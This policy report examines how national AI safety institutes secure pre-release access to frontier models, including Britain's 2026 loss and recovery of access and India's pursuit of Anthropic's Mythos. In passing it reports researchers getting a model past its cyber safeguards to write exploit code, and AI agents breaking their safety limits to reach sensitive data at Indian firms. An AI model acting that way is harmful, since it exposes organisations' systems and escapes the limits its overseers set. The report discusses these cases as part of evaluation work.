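Microsoft made agreements with three governments within two months, and their terms differ. In the United States, CAISI will evaluate Microsoft's models before release. Australia will discuss evaluation methods with the company, and Singapore will write a paper with it about how access might work. Google's agreements differ in much the same way. In the same month, it agreed to pre-deployment evaluations in the United States and to develop benchmarks in Singapore.

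Anthropic and OpenAI promised the American institute access to unreleased models in memorandums that no court would enforce, so the lack of legal force can't explain why Australia and Singapore got less. Australia's own non-binding documents could have included a similar clause.

Timing may partly explain Australia's case. Its institute was only starting work in April 2026, and a developer had little reason to promise models to a body that barely had the staff to test them. But Singapore's institute had existed for more than two years by October and had plenty of testing experience.

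The home state's advantages fit both cases better. CAISI belongs to the government with the most power over these companies and has been named their main point of contact there for testing. It can also bring in government experts who work with classified information. But the Australian and Singaporean governments may have cared more about investment, skills and access for their own businesses. The agreements alone can't settle this, because they don't record what a government asked for and failed to get.

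### What happened in practice

An institute can also get a model without a published promise. Britain's institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with the American institute, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The American institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic only two months later. So Australia may have received unreleased models even though its memorandum has no access clause.

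The Australian government has hinted at more than its memorandums contain. In *AI Safety Forum*, a speech given in Sydney in mid-2026, Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said the institute had begun testing frontier models "with technical partners" in its first month. He described it as already inside the "engine rooms" of frontier AI, and said work was under way "while models are still in the lab". This sounds like pre-deployment testing, but Charlton named no developer or model and didn't say whether the models were unreleased.

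The "technical partners" may be government agencies rather than AI companies. Australia's AI Safety Institute uses that phrase for the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, and CSIRO, its national science agency. Most of what Charlton said would still be true if the institute and CSIRO had bought ordinary access to a model already on sale and tested it together. His speech is good evidence that the institute was testing something, but not that a developer had given it early access.

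Developers can credit outside testers in a system card, the safety report they publish about a model. Credit to Australian testers for work done before the launch would be strong evidence of access. Leaving an institute out would be much weaker evidence that it had no access, because the company decides whom to credit and some governments may prefer to keep their work secret. An institute might also have contributed tests that another country's staff ran. Repeated omissions would be stronger evidence if the same company regularly named its British and American testers.

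The companies' more general accounts of government testing name few countries. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with the American and British institutes, and in April 2026 Anthropic added Japan to its list. Japan is the most interesting case for Singapore, India and Australia because, like them, it isn't home to any of these companies. Anthropic says its arrangements in the three countries it lists have provided "early access and technical information sharing", but not which country got which. If Japan did receive unreleased models, Australia and Singapore could ask for the same terms. If it received only information, Anthropic promised Australia less than the word "mirrors" in its Australian announcement suggested.

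## How Britain lost and regained early access in 2026

Britain's institute has the longest record of testing models before release, but it has never had the power to require access. In September 2026, Anthropic launched a model without first showing it to the institute, and the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their newest models from the institute. By mid-October, the British government said the institute was testing the latest models again.

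The institute's access changed within weeks, although its staff, methods and legal position stayed the same, as far as anyone has reported. This is the closest thing to a natural experiment on voluntary access (a case where outside events change one factor and leave the others mostly unchanged). It is a rough one, because it involves only one country and a handful of models, and there is no agreed explanation for the change.

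### What Britain had to lose

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The institute released its findings six days later. It had about 100 staff and £360 million of government money, which appears to be a total rather than a yearly budget. CAISI was due to receive about $10 million for the year. By August the British institute had evaluated more than 30 frontier models, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*.

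Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that on 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was among "only a handful of organisations" to have both Mythos and Fable, a related Anthropic model, before their release. But the government had shown little interest in making this access a legal requirement. Asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

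There were warnings that summer that Britain's access was not secure. In June the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes. The same month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which relied on one unnamed source, called this the first such request before a launch. In July researchers told Parliament that Britain could not rely on access to the most advanced AI, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*.

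In August CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their lists of partners with access to restricted models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

### From Mythos 5.1 to Gemini 4 Argon

On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 with relaxed safeguards to approved partners only. The company said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. It also said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners, in the US and abroad, as soon as possible, according to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of Politico's later reporting.

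By 9 September the Financial Times had reported that the British institute did not get to test the model before its launch. Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Unnamed British officials told the Financial Times they saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites Financial Times sources who said the decision also caused concern inside the institute. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described a British fear that only Washington would review frontier models in future.

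The Cabinet Office did not deny the report. Its spokesperson said that "only last week" the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the matter in the House of Commons on 9 September. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, agreed that AI posed risks to national security, but his reply, as quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, did not mention access.

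The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, gave the fullest official account in a September letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. Byrne had complained on 7 September that the institute took almost two months to respond to a meeting request (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). De Zoete wrote that, according to Anthropic, "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model" when the company released it. He also mentioned the Astra test (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*) and said that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models.

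On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give their newest models to the British institute until the US government had tested them. Politico cited an unnamed senior US official and an unnamed person with knowledge of the matter. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices that had approached OpenAI in June. The official said the US wanted to review the models and secure American systems before its partners got access to the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". Anthropic declined to comment, and neither OpenAI nor the White House responded immediately. ITPro understood the request to cover the three models launched that week, while Mint and enikos.gr refer only to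 the companies' new models.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its position. American developers could now give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian summary of the Telegraph story, lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the companies whose models the institute would get. On 12 October, The Indian Express reported, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon", Google's newest model.

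### What officials have confirmed

British officials have said on the record that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1, that it tested Astra before public release, and that it was testing Argon by 12 October. Narayan also said Britain had worked closely with the US government "to retain access" for the institute, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

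The White House request, the reason for it and its reversal are known only from press reports, in which no named American official confirms any of them. The reports differ on how forceful the request was. Politico wrote that the White House "asked" the companies, Bloomberg that it "told" them, and LBC called the result a ban. None mentions a legal order.

"Retain" is a careful word because it implies that the government never lost access, and ministers have never confirmed a loss beyond Mythos 5.1. But Narayan also told reporters he was confident that the institute could test the latest models "as a consequence of the conversations we've had". He would have had little reason to mention those conversations if the tests had never been in doubt.

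The government's usual secrecy makes gaps in access hard to spot. In January 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access to their latest models as Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. Narayan answered that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models it is testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). So we cannot infer from official silence about a model such as Opus 5.5 whether the institute tested it early. Narayan made an exception for Argon when the government wanted to show that access was working.

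The Argon test is also limited evidence of a full recovery. Politico's story was about OpenAI and Anthropic, so a test of a Google model doesn't show that either company had started sharing again. Google announced Argon on 30 September, with restricted initial access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). Narayan didn't say when the institute's tests began, so they may have started only after selected customers were already using the model.

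### Seventeen days or forty

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that Britain got its access back after 17 days. They count from 24 September, when Politico published its story, to 11 October, when the Telegraph published its own. The White House must have made the request before the first date and dropped it by the second, so the hold itself may have been longer or shorter than 17 days.

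The gap is 40 days if counted from 1 September, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without a British test. This starting point is better documented, because de Zoete confirmed that the institute lacked the model. But the institute wasn't without access for all 40 days, since it tested Astra at about the time Mythos 5.1 came out.

It is not known when, or whether, the institute got access to Mythos 5.1 itself. Narayan did not name the model on 12 October, and the reports of the reversal don't say that the institute had since received it.

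The number of days is a poor measure of what a tester loses. Britain's institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, and a two-week US review would have used up all of that time, even if the US only meant to test first. The institute couldn't test Mythos 5.1 after launch either, because Anthropic offered the model only to selected American organisations.

### Anthropic's choice or Washington's request

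Press accounts disagree about why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says the US request led the company to do it. Mint says only that Anthropic "appears to have followed the request so far". If either is right, the White House had made its request by 1 September. Kommersant dates the American decision to late September and presents the withholding as a response to it, which can't be right because the model was already out by then. ITPro treats the two events as separate setbacks for the institute. None of these outlets gives a date for the request.

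The best evidence that Anthropic made its own choice is that OpenAI let the institute test Astra at about the time Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without a British test. If Washington had already asked both companies to keep new models from the British, OpenAI either ignored the request or had permission. The simpler reading is that Washington had not yet made a general request and Anthropic decided for itself. Bloomberg also reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, although a company acting on a confidential request might not explain itself either.

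However, the unnamed official described a policy under which the US government reviews each model before partners get it. OpenAI and Anthropic could both have been following this policy if American testers had finished with Astra by the end of August but were still working on Mythos 5.1. The press did not report when the American review of either model ended.

Anthropic also said in its announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access internationally, which suggests it did not feel free to choose foreign testers alone. A quarrel with the British institute is an unlikely explanation, because Anthropic left out every organisation outside the United States and had shared Mythos and Fable with the institute earlier in the year. Since then the US government had issued the June order and, if CNBC was right, begun to approve the companies' partner lists. After that order,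 Anthropic had more reason than OpenAI to treat a White House preference as an instruction, or to hold a model back before anyone asked.

The most likely cause is a combination of Anthropic's own choice and pressure from Washington. Anthropic set the terms of its launch, but the US government had recently cut off its foreign users. The later hold on both companies looks more clearly like Washington's doing, since it reportedly ended when Washington changed its mind. Politico reports that the companies had to choose between withholding models from the institute and displeasing the White House. That pressure is enough to make a request effective without any legal penalty. The date of the request would settle much of the argument, but it is not public. If the request came before 1 September, the Mythos 5.1 decision would look like compliance, and if it came later, the decision would look like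 Anthropic's own.

Who can restore access depends on why it was lost. An institute can try to win back a reluctant company by offering tighter security or a narrower test. If the company is following its home government's wishes, the institute needs its ministers to negotiate with that government. Britain tried both approaches. De Zoete wrote that his staff were "in daily conversation with industry partners, including Anthropic", while Narayan lobbied for the American reversal, according to the Telegraph.

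### Whether smaller institutes could do the same

De Zoete's letter applies directly to the institutes of Singapore, India and Australia because they are outside the United States. He was relaying what Anthropic had said, but there is some independent support for it. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 on 10 September after months of talks, and Bloomberg reported that it still did not have Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The policy the US official described to Politico concerned America's partners in general. The press may have focused on Britain because few other countries had early access to lose.

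The recovery is much harder to generalise. The Telegraph's report of the reversal was about Britain, and no account of it suggests that Washington gave the same permission for other countries. Three days after that report, Anthropic still ruled out priority access for Singapore. That may have been the company's own preference, but it shows that the British reversal did not lead to access for every country.

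Britain had a lot to bargain with. Its institute was larger and better funded than CAISI, so the US government had a practical reason to want its help. In May, according to The Indian Express, the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting models that resembled the British approach in some ways. Britain also had good political connections. Burnham had given Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table, and Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III with helping ministers and technology executives talk. Few other governments can offer executives a meeting with a king, though a small institute can build up expertise over several years.

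It isn't clear which of these advantages mattered most. The press accounts credit lobbying, and none says that Washington relented because of the institute's technical work. That work may still have helped Narayan make his case, but it didn't prevent the hold. Singapore's language skills would do little to persuade a White House that wants to go first. Australia is a close American ally and might get a hearing, though its new institute had less to offer in return.

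When Washington imposes a hold, an institute with no early access of its own loses nothing directly. But if it relies on British findings, it can lose those, because Britain can't share results on a model it hasn't had access to.

Narayan said that countries that rely on someone else's technology have to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Cavanaugh and Camilleri drew a similar conclusion in November and urged the institute to do more work that doesn't depend on privileged access, such as helping private British testing firms and developing Inspect, its open-source software for running evaluations, which several other national institutes already use. Smaller institutes can follow this advice more easily than they can repeat Britain's lobbying, because they keep their software and trained staff even if a developer withholds a model.

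The British government mentioned no new interruption in its statements at the end of November. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, citing a letter to him from the AI Security Institute (2026). The government published the letter the same day. The institute warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

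Burnham also asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. The government's latest budget had put another £500 million into a package that includes testing frontier AI and strengthening cyber defences, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. But the government did not announce any power to make a company accept a test.

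In the same statement, Burnham offered the institute's capabilities and expertise to other countries. A government that accepts could learn British methods whatever Washington does, but it could get British results on unreleased American models only while the developers and the White House let Britain test them.

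## India's attempts to secure access to restricted models

India spent much of 2026 trying to get access to Claude Mythos, a model made by the American company Anthropic. Its national cyber security agency had access by early November, about seven months after Anthropic announced the model. The agency wanted to use Mythos to find weak points in Indian computer systems, not to measure how dangerous the model is. India's safety institute had no visible part in the effort.

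### Requests to Anthropic and Washington

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and restricted it to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, which use it to find and fix flaws in important software. About 40 companies had early access, most of them American and none Indian, according to Outlook Business' *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Despite Security Concerns*.

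The Indian government worried most about its banks. Many of them run old software, and a model like Mythos could find and exploit flaws faster than the banks could fix them. Later in April the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, met the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, to assess the risk. She told the banks to set up a joint system for responding to threats and to hire the best security specialists they could find.

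Indian officials sought access to Mythos from Anthropic directly, and the IT ministry spent nearly two months in talks with the US administration, according to Myind's *India secures early access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* (2026), which relays reporting by the Economic Times. Anthropic's consent alone might not have been enough, because the White House had reportedly stopped the company from widening access. The Indian government asked specifically for access for CERT-In, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team, which is responsible for the security of the Indian internet, and declined to lobby for individual companies.

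On 2 June Anthropic said it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The next day Indian officials said that fewer than ten Indian organisations, in cyber security, telecoms, banking and finance, had access. They withheld the names, and one official said Anthropic had asked the new members to keep quiet for a few days. India's big IT services companies were not included, although firms around the world depend on their code.

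It is less clear whether any government agency could use the model in June. Business Standard's *Govt's cybersecurity efforts get Anthropic's Claude Mythos boost* and The Indian Express' *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that four had received access: CERT-In, the home ministry's cybercrime centre, the centre that protects power stations and other critical systems, and the telecom department's anti-fraud platform. But the Indian Express headline said only that agencies were "set to get" the model, and Anthropic required new members to pass security checks first. In November, the newspaper wrote that CERT-In had been "in contention" in June. Anthropic had probably selected the agencies by then, but CERT-In may never have started using the model before a US order intervened on 12 June.

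### Using a model for defence and measuring its dangers

India wanted what might be called defensive access, which lets an organisation find its own weaknesses by using a model. A safety institute wants evaluative access, which lets it measure what a model can do and how well the model's safeguards work. Officials call both "testing", which makes them easy to confuse.

Suppose a bank gives Mythos the code of its payment system, and the model finds 40 flaws. The bank is safer once it repairs them, but nobody knows how many flaws the code contained, so the model may have found nearly all of them or only a tenth. An institute would build a test system with a known number of flaws, such as 50, and count how many the model can find and exploit. If the model exploits 40, its success rate is 80 per cent, which the institute can compare with that of last year's model or a human expert. The institute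 can also repeat the test with the safeguards switched off, and study dangers that don't concern the bank's software, such as help with making a pathogen.

The bank will want to keep using the model as its software changes. The institute may need only a few weeks of access, but it needs them before release. The bank also has to run the model on its real code, while the institute can use invented targets that contain no secrets.

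In April, Britain's institute had access to Mythos to evaluate it, while JPMorgan Chase, an American bank, had access to use it for defence. India's public requests were for defensive access. In July, S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's top civil servant, said India wanted to "stress-test our systems" with Anthropic's technology, according to Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). India would learn a lot about its own systems from such a test, but rather little about Mythos.

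Users with this kind of defensive access can learn something about a model's dangers, even though it is not strictly pre-deployment access. In June, researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing member, found a way around the safeguards of a newer Anthropic model, and their report led to the US order.

### The export directive of June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a few Glasswing partners for defensive work. The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

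On 12 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos without a licence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) names both models, as does Bloomberg's account of Lutnick's letter, which Business Standard published as *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Some Indian coverage, including a Free Press Journal report on 15 June, mentioned only Fable 5, and other reports mentioned only Mythos.

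The order applied to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Lutnick used an "is-informed letter", which tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. US export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which is why the order applied to Anthropic's staff. The letter cited one power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and another to keep American technology from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, a law firm's analysis, describes it as novel to treat an AI model as subject to these rules, or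 access to one as an export.

Anthropic thought the order was disproportionate. It said it had tested several weaker models and all of them could produce the same exploit code as Fable 5. It also said that CAISI had examined its old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had a great deal to lose in the dispute, and Lutnick's letter gave no reasons against which to check the company's account. But the episode shows that a customer's conduct may matter little, since India's loss of access did not depend on any Indian organisation doing something wrong.

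On 26 June the US government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

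| Model | Before 12 June | 12 to 30 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Glasswing members | Not named in Anthropic's notice, but India's access to "Mythos" reportedly stopped | Unclear for foreign members |
| Fable 5 | General public, from 9 June | Nobody | General public worldwide |
| Mythos 5 | A few Glasswing partners, from 9 June | Nobody until 26 June, then some US organisations | Some US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

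Gupta (2026), in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*, reported on 5 July that Washington had kept its export restrictions on Mythos 5. That contradicts both Anthropic and the account of Lutnick's letter. India no longer faced a formal ban, but in practice it still needed Washington's approval, because Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations and was still "coordinating" with the US government about foreign ones.

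Anthropic said the US restrictions did not affect its other models, which should have included Mythos Preview, the older model it had offered to India. Yet *Cert-In operationalises AI war room to work on frontier AI models* (Aryan, 2026) reported that the restrictions halted the four Indian agencies' access. Anthropic may have stopped admitting foreign members to Glasswing, or replaced Mythos Preview with Mythos 5 for its partners. Lutnick's phrase "the Mythos or Fable models" could also cover Mythos Preview. Neither Anthropic nor the Indian government has publicly explained why the agencies' access stopped.

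### A spoken assurance

Krishnan brought up the cutoff in Washington on 25 June, while the order was still in force. He was there for a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on technology supply chains that India had joined earlier in the year. He said India needed to know whether American AI could be reliable, because "we can't have abrupt cutoffs".

He came away with an "understanding" that "for trusted partners, access will not be an issue", according to Open Magazine's *US, India Working on Structured Framework for Safe Rollout*. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of the talks, was more guarded, speaking of sensitive national security discussions and a "gradual, measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models.

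Indian headlines made this sound much firmer. The OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies*, a page that collects press coverage, lists one headline that called it a "massive AI guarantee" and another that said India "secures" a guarantee. But neither government published a text, and neither official mentioned one. Krishnan didn't say whether Washington had named India as a trusted partner, which models the assurance covered, or how much warning India would get before another cutoff.

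Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, but to the whole world, so its return was not evidence that the assurance had worked. IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) reports that on 13 July Krishnan said India was still negotiating a formal process for access to Mythos and acknowledged that US export restrictions were a hurdle. CERT-In did not get access for more than another three months. The assurance may have helped in the end, but it gave India nothing it could cite when the talks dragged on.

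### The proposal for a trusted corridor

In May, Chaudhuri (2026) proposed a more formal arrangement in *Securing Access to Frontier AI*, a "Trusted AI Corridor" between India and the United States. The two governments would agree on protocols that make it legal and routine for American companies to share their most capable models with Indian companies and officials, and India would have to give assurances in return. Chaudhuri describes the main American worry as distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one.

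He argues for a special arrangement because India is outside the American alliance system. He expects treaty and security allies such as Japan, Britain and Australia to get access first, partly because they already have procedures for handling controlled American technology. India has had to fight for each exception, and export waivers for jet engines and drones took enormous effort and, in the end, a push from the White House.

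Chaudhuri thinks the United States has reasons to agree. Microsoft and Google had invested more than 30 billion US dollars in India in eight months, and the American government wants other countries to build on American AI instead of Chinese AI. He argues that if Indian users can't get the best models from companies that are expanding in India, the Indian government will make it harder for those companies to do business there. India could do this, but the threat is weakened because India would struggle for now to replace their best products. Chaudhuri himself says that only American companies make frontier models and that putting closed Chinese models into sensitive Indian systems would border on reckless.

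The strongest objection is that the United States would still control access under a corridor. Less than four weeks after Chaudhuri published his proposal, the June order cut off citizens of every foreign country, including the allies he had ranked first for access. In September the White House reportedly asked companies to withhold new models from Britain too. India could spend years negotiating for the status of an ally and still lose access suddenly, by which time its banks and ministries might have built systems that depend on the model.

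Chaudhuri anticipated part of this, since his essay ends by observing that any party can grant or withhold access. A corridor could still reduce the damage. A written agreement might, for example, give Indian organisations a standing licence and 90 days' notice before the United States withdraws it, whereas the June order gave no notice. The notice period would let CERT-In finish repairs already under way and move its work to another model. It is doubtful that any US administration would accept these terms for a model it considers a security risk, and an agreement without them would add little to what Krishnan heard in Washington.

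Two Indian critics of case-by-case access also want clearer rules. Nikhil Narendran, a technology lawyer, told Gupta that India should ask for either the same treatment as allies or a transparent framework for trusted partners. Jaspreet Bindra, who runs an AI consultancy, warned that discretionary approvals could turn access into a bargaining tool. With published criteria, India would at least know how to qualify.

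By early December, neither government had announced a corridor. A corridor might not help with model testing anyway. Chaudhuri wrote about access for users, companies and officials, and did not mention India's safety institute. An institute would benefit only if the agreement explicitly included evaluation, because a company could otherwise give Indian banks access to its models without letting anyone test how dangerous the models are.

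### Making do with weaker models

While the talks went on, CERT-In set up what officials called a war room, an isolated environment where staff use other AI models to look for software flaws. Mint's *India tests open-source AI models to gauge cyber flaws as threats escalate* reported in July that the agency had been developing the platform for six months, so the work began before Anthropic announced Mythos. CERT-In was already using it to find flaws at leading public sector companies. Krishnan called the exercise a "dry run" for when India got the better model.

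Officials repeatedly said that the substitutes were 60 to 70 per cent as good as Mythos, but it isn't clear what the figure measures. Gupta quotes Krishnan saying that the other models are 60 to 70 per cent "as capable". According to the Prokerala report, existing models can carry out 60 to 70 per cent of the testing exercise. These claims differ because much of the exercise is preparing code, checking reported flaws and writing repairs, and a weaker model might help with most of that while missing the flaws that matter most. The ministry has not published the tests behind the figure.

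Other evidence is mixed. Early users said Mythos could find tens of thousands of flaws where an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had found about 500, according to Outlook Business. On that count, an older model has far less than 60 per cent of Mythos's ability. But when Anthropic investigated the Amazon report, it found that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. The gap between models is probably small for routine flaws and large for obscure ones. India can usefully repair many routine flaws now, but an attacker with a better model would go after the rest.

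The substitutes have a clear advantage for sensitive material, which Krishnan told reporters in July the government would have to process on its own premises. It can do this with an open-weight model, but Anthropic's restricted models run on servers outside the government's control. For the most sensitive Indian systems, a weaker model that the government can run without sending code elsewhere may be more useful than Mythos.

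### CERT-In's access in November

On 3 November, IT ministry sources said that CERT-In had gained access to Mythos. The agency was running small, controlled experiments on finding software flaws, according to The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*. It limited the data it used to avoid exposing government and infrastructure systems to a model on third-party servers. The ministry sources expected slow progress and said that "the cure should not be worse than the problem", according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*.

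The agency had recent reasons to be careful. It had just revealed that AI agents had broken their safety limits and gained access to sensitive data at Indian firms, and The Indian Express reported that the agents were Anthropic's and OpenAI's. In June, the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive cyber operations. A foreign security agency could reasonably hesitate to send Anthropic's model a list of its country's weak points, although nothing in these reports suggests that anyone would misuse Indian code.

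All of this comes from unnamed officials, and Anthropic did not immediately respond to The Indian Express. The reports don't specify which version of Mythos CERT-In received. It may have been older than Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had launched for American organisations only. It's also unclear how long the access will last or whether the terms allow CERT-In to probe the model itself. The news came about three weeks after Washington reportedly dropped its hold on Britain, but neither Indian report links the two.

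If CERT-In expands its experiments, Indian banks and power companies could become safer, but the experiments would reveal much less about the danger the agency had just reported. A model can be excellent at finding flaws in code and still break into systems it has no permission to enter. To measure how often that happens, testers have to set up situations where the model could break its limits and count the times it does.

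### What the IndiaAI Safety Institute has done

That would be natural work for the IndiaAI Safety Institute, which the government announced in January 2025, but none of the accounts of the Mythos talks or of CERT-In's experiments mention it. Glasswing is a programme for defending software, so it is unsurprising that the government put forward its cyber security agencies. The institute was also barely in a position to ask for access, since the ministry advertised for a director only in May 2026. Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, an opinion article of 1 October, treated it as not yet operational.

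The institute's home programme has been more active than the institute. The programme's second call for research proposals, in December 2024, drew more than 400, and a committee chose five projects, according to AI Spectrum India's *India selects five nationwide projects to strengthen safe and trusted AI*. The Hindustan Times article also mentions work on benchmarks designed for India. These could become useful tools for an institute, but funding a university to build a test is only an early step towards running it on a frontier model and publishing the result. By early December 2026, there was no public record of the institute having done this with any model, released or unreleased.

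The Hindustan Times article argues for a stronger institute and so may emphasize what is missing, but its central claim is hard to dismiss. It says that no Indian body is dedicated to independently assessing the models that companies release to Indian users, and that officials and executives constantly ask whether those models are safe and work in Indian languages. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reported a wider debate in September over whether India needs independent testing and binding oversight. By November the ministry was preparing a consultation paper on AI regulation that would cover safety, but ministry sources preferred to let sector regulators take the lead and mentioned no plan to make developers hand over models.

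India could begin testing without the power to compel access. CERT-In and the institute both come under the IT ministry, so the institute's researchers could design measurements for CERT-In's staff to run on Mythos, if Anthropic agreed. They could also start with Indian models. According to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*, the ministry unveiled three in early November that it had supported through the IndiaAI Mission, the largest with 26 billion parameters. These are much less capable than Mythos, so testing them would not show the institute what a frontier model can do. But the government helps pay for them, and it could make early testing a condition of the next grant.

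## What Singapore and others gain through the network of institutes

An institute that can't get an unreleased model from a developer might hope to get something from another institute. The main channel is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links the institutes of Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States but does not include India.

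Members could pass each other models, test results, methods, software or staff. So far they have shared methods and software fairly freely, along with results on models already on the market. There is no public evidence that any member has used the network to give another an unreleased model.

### The pilot of 2024

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model Meta had already released, to see whether they would get the same scores. The tests were three public benchmarks: school mathematics problems, a reading test with some unanswerable questions, and a test of ability in 14 languages. The institutes wanted to compare procedures and did not expect to learn much about Llama, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

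Singapore first scored the model at 89.9 per cent in mathematics, while Britain scored it at 94.8 and the United States at 96.4, although all three had shown it eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The teams exchanged code and logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to how their software picked out the final answer and how much text it let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent.

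On the reading test, the model scored 73.3 out of 100 when Britain ran it, 77.5 when Singapore did and 82.7 when the United States did. Nobody had made a mistake this time, but the Americans had spent longer refining their instructions and, unlike the other two, had asked the model to reason before answering.

Gaps of this size could change a safety decision. If the mathematics test had measured a dangerous ability and governments had agreed to act on any score above 95 per cent, the United States would have acted on the first set of results and the other two would not have. If Singapore had tested alone, it would have had little reason to suspect an error.

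### Ten languages

In the pilot, Llama did better in English than in any other language, and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. The second exercise tested whether models' safeguards also weaken outside English. Singapore and Japan led this work, and Britain led a separate strand on cyber security. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes presented its first account in Paris in February 2025, as *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

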